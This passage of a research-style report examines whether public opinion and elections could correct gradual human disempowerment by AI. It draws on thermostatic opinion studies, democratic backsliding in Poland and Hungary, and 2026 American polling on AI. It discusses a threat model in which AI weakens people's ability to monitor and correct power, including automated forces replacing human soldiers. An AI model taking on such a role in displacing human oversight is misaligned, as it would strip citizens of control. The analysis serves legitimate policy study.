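The last item matters most for gradual disempowerment. Tobacco companies spent heavily on lobbying and on casting doubt on the science, but smoking itself did not stop doctors from counting deaths, judges from ordering companies to hand over documents, or citizens from voting. Lead came closer to weakening society's ability to correct the harm, since it impaired children's thinking, but there were still more than enough capable scientists and officials to remove it from petrol.

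## How to check whether demand can still produce correction

Whether the public can correct gradual disempowerment depends on how reliably public demand moves policy in normal times, and on whether it would still do so while people were losing influence.

The second half of the thermostatic model covers normal times. In it, the government reacts to last year's R, the gap between the policy people want and the policy they have:

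ΔP = a + b × (last year's R)

Here *b* is the share of the gap that the government closes each year, and *a* is whatever it would have done anyway, such as carrying out its own party's programme. Suppose *a* is zero and people keep wanting the same amount. If *b* is 0.3, the government closes nine-tenths of the gap in about seven years. If *b* is 0.1, that takes 22 years. If *b* is zero, the gap stays the same however long people demand correction.

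### What sets the speed of response

*Dynamics of public opinion and policy response under proportional and plurality elections* (McGann, Dellepiane-Avellaneda and Bartle, 2022) compares the Netherlands with the United Kingdom. Dutch parties win seats in proportion to their votes and govern in coalitions. In the UK, the candidate with the most votes in each constituency wins its seat, and one party usually governs alone.

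They measured policy as non-defence government spending as a share of GDP, after removing the automatic cost of unemployment. For R, they combined poll questions about whether taxes and spending should rise or fall into one yearly scale, on which one unit is one standard deviation.

| Effect on spending, in points of GDP | Netherlands, 1975–2015 | United Kingdom, 1970–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| One year of opinion one unit further left, over the next four years | +0.96 | +0.44 |
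| Year with the largest effect | Third | First |
| A Labour prime minister, each year | +0.53 (could be chance) | +1.52 |

In Britain, the party in power affected spending much more than opinion did. When opinion was neutral, spending fell by 0.89 points of GDP a year under the Conservatives and rose by 0.63 under Labour. Opinion had to move two units to the left to cancel out the Conservative cuts (0.89 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 2). It reached that level around 1990, after eleven years of Conservative government, and the cuts more or less stopped.

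Voters could have changed the government sooner, but they chose mainly on competence. When opinion moved one unit to the left, Labour's lead over the Conservatives grew by 1.9 points. A 1.7-point shift towards the Conservatives in perceived competence was enough to cancel that gain, and the competence measure had a standard deviation of six points. A British government can therefore keep moving policy away from what voters want for years, as long as they trust the opposition even less.

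The Dutch response was about twice as strong but slower, because parties, parliamentary inquiries, unions and employers negotiate before policy changes. The response did not require an election. In the early 1990s, as opinion turned against spending, the Dutch Labour Party helped cut disability benefits that many of its own members wanted to keep. Its coalition partner could have formed a majority without it, so Labour stayed in the coalition and bargained for concessions.

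Two countries are too few to show that the electoral system caused the difference. The effect of opinion in Britain is also fragile, since it disappeared when McGann and colleagues started their data in 1948. In the Netherlands, all three main parties were telling voters in the early 1990s that reform was necessary, so politicians may have shifted public opinion before they responded to it.

The British parties also want opposite things on the size of the state. The governing party might be less resistant to acting on a new harm, but there might also be no party pressing for action.

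### Whose demand moves policy

Policy can follow average opinion even when some groups have much more influence than others. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes to federal policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated what people on middle incomes and people in the richest tenth wanted, and counted the powerful interest groups on each side. In a regression that included all three, the rich and the interest groups had clear effects, while people on middle incomes had almost none.

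The main rebuttal was *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien. They pointed out that the middle and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. When two groups want nearly the same things, a regression can hardly separate their influence on policy. Gilens had earlier looked only at proposals on which the two groups' support differed by at least ten points, and found that policy followed the rich.

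So middle-income Americans often get what they want, but usually when richer people want it too. In the version of gradual disempowerment that Davidson finds most plausible, a small elite keeps its power. That elite would gain from the harm that everybody else wanted to correct, and the data on both sides of this dispute include few such cases.

Gilens and Page also found that even when 80 percent of the public favoured a change, the government made it only 43 percent of the time. American institutions make any change difficult, whoever wants it, and correcting a growing harm nearly always requires change.

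### Sensor, signal and means of acting

For public demand to correct a harm, news and statistics must register the harm; votes, strikes and protests must carry the demand to the state; and the state must be able to act and have a reason to. These correspond to the sensor, wire and boiler in a heating system. Kulveit and colleagues don't use this comparison, but their argument implies that AI could weaken all three parts.

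| Part | What it relies on now | How AI could weaken it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | People who gather, check and spread information | AI systems write and select most of what people read, and government becomes too complex to follow | Can outsiders measure the harm without help from those who cause it? |
| Signal | Employers who need workers, and a state that cannot foresee every protest | Strikes no longer stop production, and surveillance lets the state break up protests early | Do strikes and protests still win concessions? |
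| Means of acting | A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials | The state lives on AI profits, and AI systems carry out its orders | How much revenue comes from people's work, and which orders can a human official refuse? |

For the last row, Kulveit and colleagues use the example of rentier states, which rely on oil revenue or similar income. A government that does not need to tax its people has less reason to consult them, and it can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

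The parallel is good, but the evidence for it is mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Established institutions may therefore survive when the state no longer depends on taxpayers, at least while it still needs people for everything besides taxes.

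Every state so far, even a dictatorship, has depended on human soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated forces would remove this limit on state power, and with it the threat of revolt that has restrained governments for millennia.

The signals would weaken at different rates. A strike works because the employer loses output, so it loses its force as soon as AI can do the work. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them, which counts against the argument that political influence depends on economic usefulness. But pensioners belong to a society that still runs on human work, and most younger voters expect to draw a pension one day. There has never been a democracy in which almost all voters were economically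 unnecessary.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue in such a country but to decide less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and other AI systems would apply the laws. Repairing one part of the system could also weaken another. For example, if AI takes people's jobs and the government replaces their wages with a public income, they escape poverty but rely for their living on a state that no longer needs them.

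### A harm that weakens its own correction

A small model with invented numbers shows what is different about this kind of harm. Score a harm from 0 to 100 and let it grow by a fixed amount each year. If it is an ordinary harm, the public gets a fifth of it removed every year. If it is a loss of public control, the public's power to remove it shrinks as the harm grows, so at a score of 40 people have only 60 percent of their original power:

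yearly change = growth − 0.2 × harm × (1 − harm ÷ 100)

| Growth per year | Ordinary harm settles at | Loss of control settles at | Correction fails if it starts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 20 | 28 | 72 |
| 6 | 30 | Never settles | It always fails |

When growth rises from 4 to 6 units a year, the ordinary harm gets 50% worse, but the loss of control goes from contained to total because the public can never remove more than 5 units a year. Starting late also matters much more for the loss of control. At a growth rate of 4 units a year, people can contain the loss if they begin before it reaches 72 units, which takes 18 years when nobody acts, but the same effort fails after that.

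The model assumes that correction weakens as the harm grows, which is the point in dispute. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people would keep their influence through wealth, formal power, and truthful AI that serves its users' interests. Wages would disappear, but the income from AI would go to the people who own it. If AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax it at more than 50 percent and distribute the revenue. When government became too complex to follow, each person could have an AI to represent their political interests. If he is right, AI would improve the sensor and the signal, and the public's power might grow as AI spread.

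This is a stronger reply on behalf of humanity than on behalf of the public. Davidson himself says that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital, and he mostly accepts that the state would have less reason to serve everyone else. Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds would require a government that still answers to voters. An honest adviser could tell redundant workers what was happening but couldn't restore their power to strike.

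People can also keep formal power after losing real influence. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the example of kings in an interview with Robert Wiblin: they began with absolute power and ended as figureheads with little freedom to act. British monarchs still give their assent to every law, but none has refused it since 1708. The example also supports Davidson, because at least some English kings saw that they were losing power and resisted. Charles I fought a civil war over it, and James II fled the country.

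### Whether people rally to a shrinking democracy

No country has lost public control to AI, so the closest evidence comes from countries where elected leaders weaken courts, parliaments and elections. If opinion about democracy is thermostatic, public demand for democracy should rise when it is weakened.

Claassen (2023), in *In the Mood for Democracy*, which corrects data errors in his 2020 study, found that they do. He collected more than 3,700 national survey results on support for democracy from 14 survey projects, which used 52 different questions. He combined these results in a statistical model to estimate yearly support in each of 135 countries, for up to 30 years. He then used an error correction model to relate changes in support to both the level of liberal democracy and changes in that level, as rated by the research project V-Dem.

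When democracy expanded by one standard deviation, support for it fell by 0.061 standard deviations in the same year (standard error 0.024), and by 0.088 in total before it began to recover. Support rose by the same amounts when democracy shrank. In Venezuela, for example, support for democracy rose after Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and rose further as he dismantled democratic institutions.

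Even if this result is right, it offers only modest help to the optimistic reply:

- The effect is small. A large loss of democracy raises support by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.
- The regression has one coefficient for gains and losses, so it assumes that people rally to a shrinking democracy as strongly as they cool towards a growing one. Only the rally matters for correction.
- The reaction came from changes in individual rights and in the power of courts and parliaments to check leaders. Changes in elections and political freedoms, which are closer to public control, had no clear effect.

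The result may also be wrong. In a country with few surveys, the true level of support could lie anywhere within a wide range, but Claassen treated the middle of that range as exact. In *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, Tai, Hu and Solt (2022) first reproduced his result. They then drew many plausible values from each range, ran the regression on each set of values and pooled the answers. The effect was no longer statistically significant, and adding about a third more survey data did not change that.

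Tai, Hu and Solt (2024) also corrected problems in their own data. They dropped 19 surveys that had mostly sampled cities, changed how they treated people who gave no answer, and fixed the weighting. Their conclusion stayed the same.

Tai and colleagues also tested whether demand affects outcomes by re-examining another of Claassen's studies, which had found that public support helps democracy survive. That effect disappeared once they allowed for uncertainty, and the extra data moved the estimates closer to zero. They suggest that elites' decisions explain short-term changes in democracy better than public support does.

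Claassen's result also depends on how he coded the answers, including whether "fairly good" counts as support for democracy and how to treat "don't know". In *Revisiting the Evidence on Thermostatic Response to Democratic Change*, Hu, Tai and Solt (2024) tried 16 reasonable combinations of these choices. None produced a statistically significant fall in support after democracy expanded, and 11 produced a significant rise within three decades. If people slowly come to value democracy by living in one, those in a weakened democracy might come to expect less, as shifting baselines would predict.

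The critics have the stronger case, but they have not shown that people fail to react. A small yearly effect would be hard to find in data this noisy, and Tai and colleagues say that Claassen's claims "may well be true". For now, there is no good evidence that the public as a whole becomes more supportive of democracy when democracy declines.

### Whether voters punish their own side

People can say they support democracy in a survey without giving anything up, but defending it in an election may mean voting for a party they dislike. In *Democracy in America*, Graham and Svolik (2020) measured what Americans would sacrifice to defend it. They asked people to choose between pairs of invented candidates who differed in party, policies and personal background. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party.

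Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 percent of the vote on average. In match-ups that resembled real elections, with a typical Democrat against a typical Republican, they lost only about 3.5 percent. When the more democratic candidate belonged to the other party, about 13 percent of people were willing to vote for that candidate. Strong partisans and people with extreme policy views were the least willing.

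People might behave better in an experiment than in a polling booth, so Graham and Svolik also used a real election. The night before Montana's special election for the House of Representatives in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so their votes showed how each area leaned before the assault. Gianforte won by about six points. Graham and Svolik concluded that only a small fraction of Americans put democratic principles first when they vote.

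A loss of 3.5 percent can decide a close election. But a politician with a safe majority has little to fear from it, and such politicians are in the best position to weaken democracy.

### Poland and Hungary

Two recent elections show that voters can still remove governments that have weakened democracy. In Poland, the Law and Justice party took control of the constitutional court, public television and the council that nominates judges after it came to power in 2015. It lost its majority in October 2023, when 74 percent of voters turned out.

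Repairing the damage has been much harder than winning the election. The new coalition under Donald Tusk lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, blocked the coalition's main court reforms. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice also backed, narrowly won the election to succeed him.

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary for 16 years. According to Newswav's *What next for Hungary after Orbán's seismic election defeat?* (2026), he used his two-thirds majority to pass a new constitution, rewrite the electoral system and reshape the judiciary. On 12 April 2026, he lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) reports that Tisza won 53 percent of the vote and 138 of the 199 seats, because the electoral system favours the largest party. Orbán's rules had previously helped his own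 party, but this time they gave Tisza enough seats to change the constitution. Magyar therefore has much more power to reverse the erosion than Tusk has had.

Hungarian voters had passed up three earlier chances to remove the government, in 2014, 2018 and 2022, and it isn't clear that they were mainly defending democracy in 2026. Magyar campaigned against corruption as well as for the rule of law, and Central European Times' *Hungary's political earthquake* (2026) describes a stagnant economy. His party had barely existed four years earlier, which fits the British pattern in which voters remove a government once they find a competent alternative, whatever they think of its policies. Democracy may have recovered partly because the government that weakened it had also become unpopular for other reasons.

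In Poland and Hungary, people voted out ruling parties that had tilted the news and the courts in their own favour, which is encouraging evidence that votes can still work as a signal. But both states depended on human work. People counted the ballots, and a leader who wanted to ignore the result would have needed police and soldiers to cooperate. These cases therefore cannot show whether elections could still remove a government in a state that no longer needed its citizens' work.

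Voters in both countries could also name the people responsible and replace them. A government elected to stop gradual disempowerment would inherit the same AI systems as its predecessor and face the same foreign rivals using them. It could restrict AI and require firms and ministries to employ people, but the country would probably become poorer than its rivals, and voters would have to accept this at every election.

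## Applying the tests to public opinion on AI

Every democracy still depends on human work, so for now voters can make their government act on AI if enough of them want it to. American pollsters started asking about AI in daily life in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and they have repeated some questions often enough to track concern over time. Five years of polling is too little data for the kind of regression that Wlezien ran on defence, but it can show whether worry, demand for correction and salience have moved together.

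### What the repeated questions show

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) contains the longest series on worry. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a similar question about people's day-to-day lives. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's figures on workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete.

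The most useful series on demand and salience come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is not a neutral source. It says it develops and distributes "winning progressive messages", and its *Our Mission* lists pollsters from Global Strategy Group, GBAO and Impact Research, which work mainly for Democrats. Its question wording could inflate the share of people who want regulation, but is less likely to distort the change between two polls that used the same words.

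| Measure | Question | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Worry | AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Worry | AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
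| Worry | AI will mean fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64% (2024), 71% (2026) |
| Worry | Technology could make my job obsolete, workers only (Saad) | 20% (2025), 27% (2026) |
| Demand | Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% (December 2025), 66% (October 2026) |
| Salience | AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7% (December 2025), 11% (August 2026), 16% (September), 21% (October) |

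In Pew's series, concern about AI jumped once and then stayed high. The jump came between mid-December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and early August 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Concern rose from an average of 37.5 percent in 2021 and 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, then averaged 51 percent in 2025 and 2026, so about 93 percent of the rise lasted, or (51 − 37.5) ÷ (52 − 37.5). By that measure, concern about AI has not followed Downs's cycle. But there has been more striking AI news since 2023, so the later polls may reflect new alarm as well as lasting concern from the first jump.

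The national figure has been flat since 2023, but two age groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 to 47 percent.

The trend in Gallup's series depends on the starting year. The share of people who believe AI does more harm than good has risen by eight points since 2025 but is the same as in 2023. Quinnipiac's eleven-point rise also begins in 2025, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent over the same period. Much of that rise may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion, and less from people who had expected AI to do more good.

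Demand for correction is high on every question. Only 12 percent told Navigator that they wanted less regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) came closest to measuring relative preference, the gap between the policy people want and the policy they have. It found in February and March 2026 that 65 percent thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Questions about government spending usually mention no trade-off, but in September Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 86 percent were in favour.

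Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 63 percent of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that AP-NORC found 64 percent in September. The two polls cannot show whether opinion moved between those months, because Pew let people answer "not sure", which 16 percent did, while the AP-NORC figures add up to almost 100 percent without such an answer.

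Salience has grown much faster than worry or demand, but from a very low level. In Navigator's October poll, AI rose to tie with crime and taxes as a priority for the president and Congress, but more people chose inflation (61 percent) and jobs (44 percent). According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35 percent told AP-NORC in October that AI was among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy.

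Gallup's pre-election poll gave a similar order. Saad (2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the leading issues in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. Half of Americans called the economy and healthcare extremely important, and 30 percent said the same of data-centre construction, according to a Chinese news report, 每经网's *最新民调：美国选民对中期选举关注度创历史新高* (2026).

Demand for AI regulation has grown similarly in Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed the public for *How do people feel about AI?* in the winter of 2022–23 and again in late 2024. The share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 to 72 percent. The question measured comfort rather than whether people think the government does too little, and two surveys cannot establish when the rise began. They do show that the growth in demand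 was not only an American reaction to American politics.

### What caused the rise

Experienced harm is a poor explanation for the jump in 2023, because few people could have lost a job, or much else, to a chatbot by that August. Three years later, fear about jobs still seemed more widespread than job losses. Hale (2026), in *'The world of work is changing fast'*, concluded in July that most workers feared AI although it was not replacing them. The Next Web (2026) counted more than 96,000 job cuts at technology companies by mid-June. Even if AI had caused all of them and all were in the United States, they would amount to fewer than one in a thousand American jobs.

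People with the most experience of AI are the least worried. In Navigator's poll, 26 percent of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58 percent of people who seldom or never used it. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 62 percent of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society. People who dislike AI probably avoid it, so this doesn't prove that using AI reduces worry. It may not, since Pew found that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026 while worry hardly changed.

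Non-users can also suffer harm. AI may raise their electricity bills or produce a fake nude picture of their daughter.

Young adults' concern is more plausibly a response to harm they have experienced. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent, and their overall concern rose by 16 points. Many of them were looking for a first job. But they may have been reacting to headlines about graduate unemployment, or to a job market that was weak for other reasons. Navigator found that 49 percent of people who were uneasy about their own finances or the national economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29 percent of people who were confident. A bad economy could therefore raise anxiety about AI even where AI had done no harm.

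News coverage explains the timing of the 2023 jump better. ChatGPT made AI a constant news story, and the warnings from prominent scientists that impressed Barnett came in the same months. The polls can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of the people quoted in it.

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, and news outlets widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. In Navigator's polls, the share of people who put AI among their top five priorities rose from 11 percent in August to 21 percent in early October. That change is too large to be chance if Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time. Worry about AI's effect on daily life did not rise. Quinnipiac polled from 24 to 27 September, after the warnings, and found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

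An elite cue, a signal from leaders about what to worry about, would produce this result if most people already had an opinion about AI and the cue mainly made them think it more urgent. But the midterm campaign peaked in the same weeks, and candidates were talking about AI too.

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so it also seems unlikely that people are following their lead. But a warning may be more believable when it goes against the speaker's commercial interest, or the companies may have influenced journalists and politicians, who then influenced everyone else.

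If cues from politicians shape concern about AI, the parties should move apart, and there are signs that they have. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, a Pew analysis that the blog prorevnews reposted, shows the parties almost level in June 2025, at 50 and 51 percent, after years in which Republicans had been more concerned. By September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In Labow's report, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The questions differ, so wording may explain part of the gap.

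A thermostatic reaction to weak regulation would look similar. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, and in December he signed an order against state AI laws. If people noticed, demand for regulation should have risen even without any new harm, and Navigator's six-point increase is consistent with that. The strongest sign of a reaction is the partisan split in Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats but fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans.

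Those answers suggest that many people judge AI regulation by who is in office. But party cannot fully explain the demand for regulation, because 61 percent of Republicans wanted more of it under a Republican president. In Britain, support for AI laws was higher after Labour took office in July 2024 than under the Conservatives, although voters who reacted only to party would have started to want less government.

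News and warnings probably explain most of the jump in worry in 2023 and, together with the election campaign, most of the rise in salience in autumn 2026. Fear for jobs is the most likely reason worry kept growing among young people. The thermostatic response probably added some demand among Democrats. All of these conclusions are uncertain because nearly all the series have too few readings to show what came first, though better data could distinguish between the explanations.

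| Explanation | What would distinguish it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced harm | Worry rises most among people whose work or bills AI has affected, whatever news they follow | Yearly interviews with the same people, matched to local job losses and electricity prices |
| News of incidents | Worry jumps within days of an incident and fades with the coverage | Weekly polls and counts of news stories |
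| Elite cues | People follow their own party's leaders, even in weeks without an incident | Weekly polls by party, and experiments that attribute one warning to different speakers |
| Thermostatic reaction | Fewer people say "too little" after a law passes, although the harm continues | A repeated "too little" or "too much" question in places with and without the law |

Some of these tests would be cheap. The Economist/YouGov poll (2026) already includes an open question for registered voters about the most important issue, and coding the answers that mention AI would give a regular measure of salience. To test for thermostatic opinion, pollsters could ask Europeans and Americans the same question about sexual deepfakes before and after a European law takes effect.

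### Scoring five harms

Birkland's checklist describes events, but most harms from AI are continuing conditions that sometimes produce an event. The table therefore scores the kind of incident through which people usually learn of each harm, counting "yes" as 1 and "partly" as ½. The scores are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change most of them by half a point.

| Condition | Sexual deepfakes | Chatbot harm to children | Data-centre costs | Job loss | AI in public decisions |
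|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Relatively rare | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Harmful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Concentrated on a place or group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Known to public and officials together | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| **Score out of 5** | **4½** | **4½** | **2½** | **2** | **½** |
| Main policy so far | Bans | New duties for companies | Local refusals and electricity pricing | Mostly proposals | EU duties, postponed |

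Sexual deepfakes have existed since 2017, and most cases stay within a school or a workplace. Around New Year 2026, though, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The victims were identifiable, and regulators found out at the same time as the public.

EU legislators used a bill already under way, the Digital Omnibus, to add a ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse to the AI Act. The European Commission had proposed the bill in November 2025, mainly to simplify digital rules. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. That was about eleven months after the Grok episode, a shorter gap than the one between the *Exxon Valdez* spill and the Oil Pollution Act. The United States had acted before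 the episode, with the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish such images and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint.

It is too early to know whether the European ban reduces the harm. People can still run image models on their own computers, where a ban on apps is hard to enforce.

Chatbot harm to children became a political issue through individual deaths. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Within two months, California passed a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. The fifth condition is only partly met because the company holds the conversations and the public learns of them later, often from a lawsuit.

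Data centres score lower because electricity bills rise slowly and developers often negotiate with officials before residents hear of a project. Yet they have drawn some of the strongest opposition. Gallup found in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and Quinnipiac found 72 percent in September. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac quoted by EconoTimes, said that public acceptance of AI is tested when it takes up a physical location.

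Those opponents can act through local government. In August 2025, St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. Ohio's regulator made large data centres served by one utility pay for most of the electricity they reserve, whether or not they use it, so that other customers would not bear the cost. A 每经网 headline in October 2026 put cancelled investment at $260 billion. A building site can therefore have some of the effects of a focusing event, even though it is neither sudden nor rare, because it ties a slow, diffuse harm to a particular place, where a council can refuse permission.

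CBS News (2026) and YouGov (2026) both found that most respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But job losses caused by AI are hard to identify, because layoffs happen every month for many reasons, employers know the reason before anyone else, and official statistics do not count the jobs that AI has replaced. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large employers report AI-related layoffs to the government. This would create an indicator of the harm, but correcting the harm would take much more.

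Growing reliance on AI in public decisions has the lowest score. A benefits office may use software to rank applications for years without there being a single day when the public learns of it. This can affect policy, as in Europe, where the Digital Omnibus banned nudification apps but postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in *The National Law Review*. For many systems that help authorities decide about benefits, policing and asylum, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, a year after the ban began to apply.

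Automated decisions can still cause a scandal. Dutch tax officials, helped by a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Journalists could tell the parents' stories because the victims were identifiable and had letters and debts to show. But this kind of scandal depends on wrong decisions. If the software had judged every family correctly, journalists would have had no victims to interview, even though officials would have come to rely on the software just as much.

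The policies line up fairly well with the scores, but five cases with scores assigned for this report are weak evidence that the checklist explains the policies. Ranking the harms by how much people would have to give up to correct them would produce nearly the same order. A ban on nudification apps takes away something that few people will defend in public. Replacing workers with AI benefits the firms that do it and many of their customers, and Downs expected that kind of problem to lose attention. A harm that scored high on the checklist but required large sacrifices to correct would help distinguish the two explanations.

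### The 2026 midterms

The American elections of 3 November 2026 tested whether concern about AI could become pressure on politicians. In April, when Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters, only 6 percent included AI or data centres.

By the autumn, candidates were behaving differently. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Those are three of the five harms on the list, and each affects people whom candidates can speak for. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

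AI does not seem to have caused that result. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits the polls, in which AI came far behind the cost of living. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI either, so even a voter who cared only about that issue would have had little reason to switch parties. In Labow's report, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

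Elections can change policy on an issue that didn't decide them, because politicians draw conclusions from the results. Transformer reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly and groups that favoured AI safety had done well, and it thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Public worry about AI had been roughly level since 2023, so in Kingdon's terms, politicians' impression of the national mood has changed more than the mood itself.

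Any law will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The hearings will probably reflect the campaign's priorities, which would put electricity prices and children's safety ahead of AI in government offices. The chain from concern to correction would be complete only if a law reduced one of these harms, and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

### What people are worried about

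The public worries mainly about AI harms that are visible and AI disasters that people can picture. Polls have not yet measured any concern about the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Navigator asked people to choose their two greatest concerns from a list of broad groups. The leading choice, at 44 percent, combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. Economic damage, such as job losses or a crash, drew 35 percent, as did a group that combined fake content, students who fail to learn and dependence on AI. Dependence is the closest of these to gradual disempowerment, but the poll did not measure how many people chose the group for that reason.

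Two poll results seem to point the other way. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an important government priority, with similar shares in both parties, and 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Both results show that people can worry about a harm they have never seen, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to act early.

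But "human control" most naturally suggests a machine that disobeys. A government could keep AI under human control in that sense and still let most people lose their influence. When Quinnipiac asked which danger worried people more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. The question offered no third option in which nobody intends harm.

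Job loss links the visible harms to the slow one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence partly because firms and states stop needing their work, so the 71 percent who expect fewer jobs are worried about a real part of the process. But they may ask for a remedy, such as a public income, that doesn't address the rest of it.

Pollsters could measure the missing concern directly by asking people every year how worried they are that ordinary citizens will have less say in how the country is run because companies and governments rely on AI. They could also ask whether the government is doing too much or too little about it. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), which surveyed 1,133 Americans that January, offers a model for more specific questions about which decisions people would hand over to AI. The series would need to start soon, because people who grow up with AI making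 many public decisions may come to regard that as normal, and without earlier answers nobody could tell whether they had stopped minding or had never minded.
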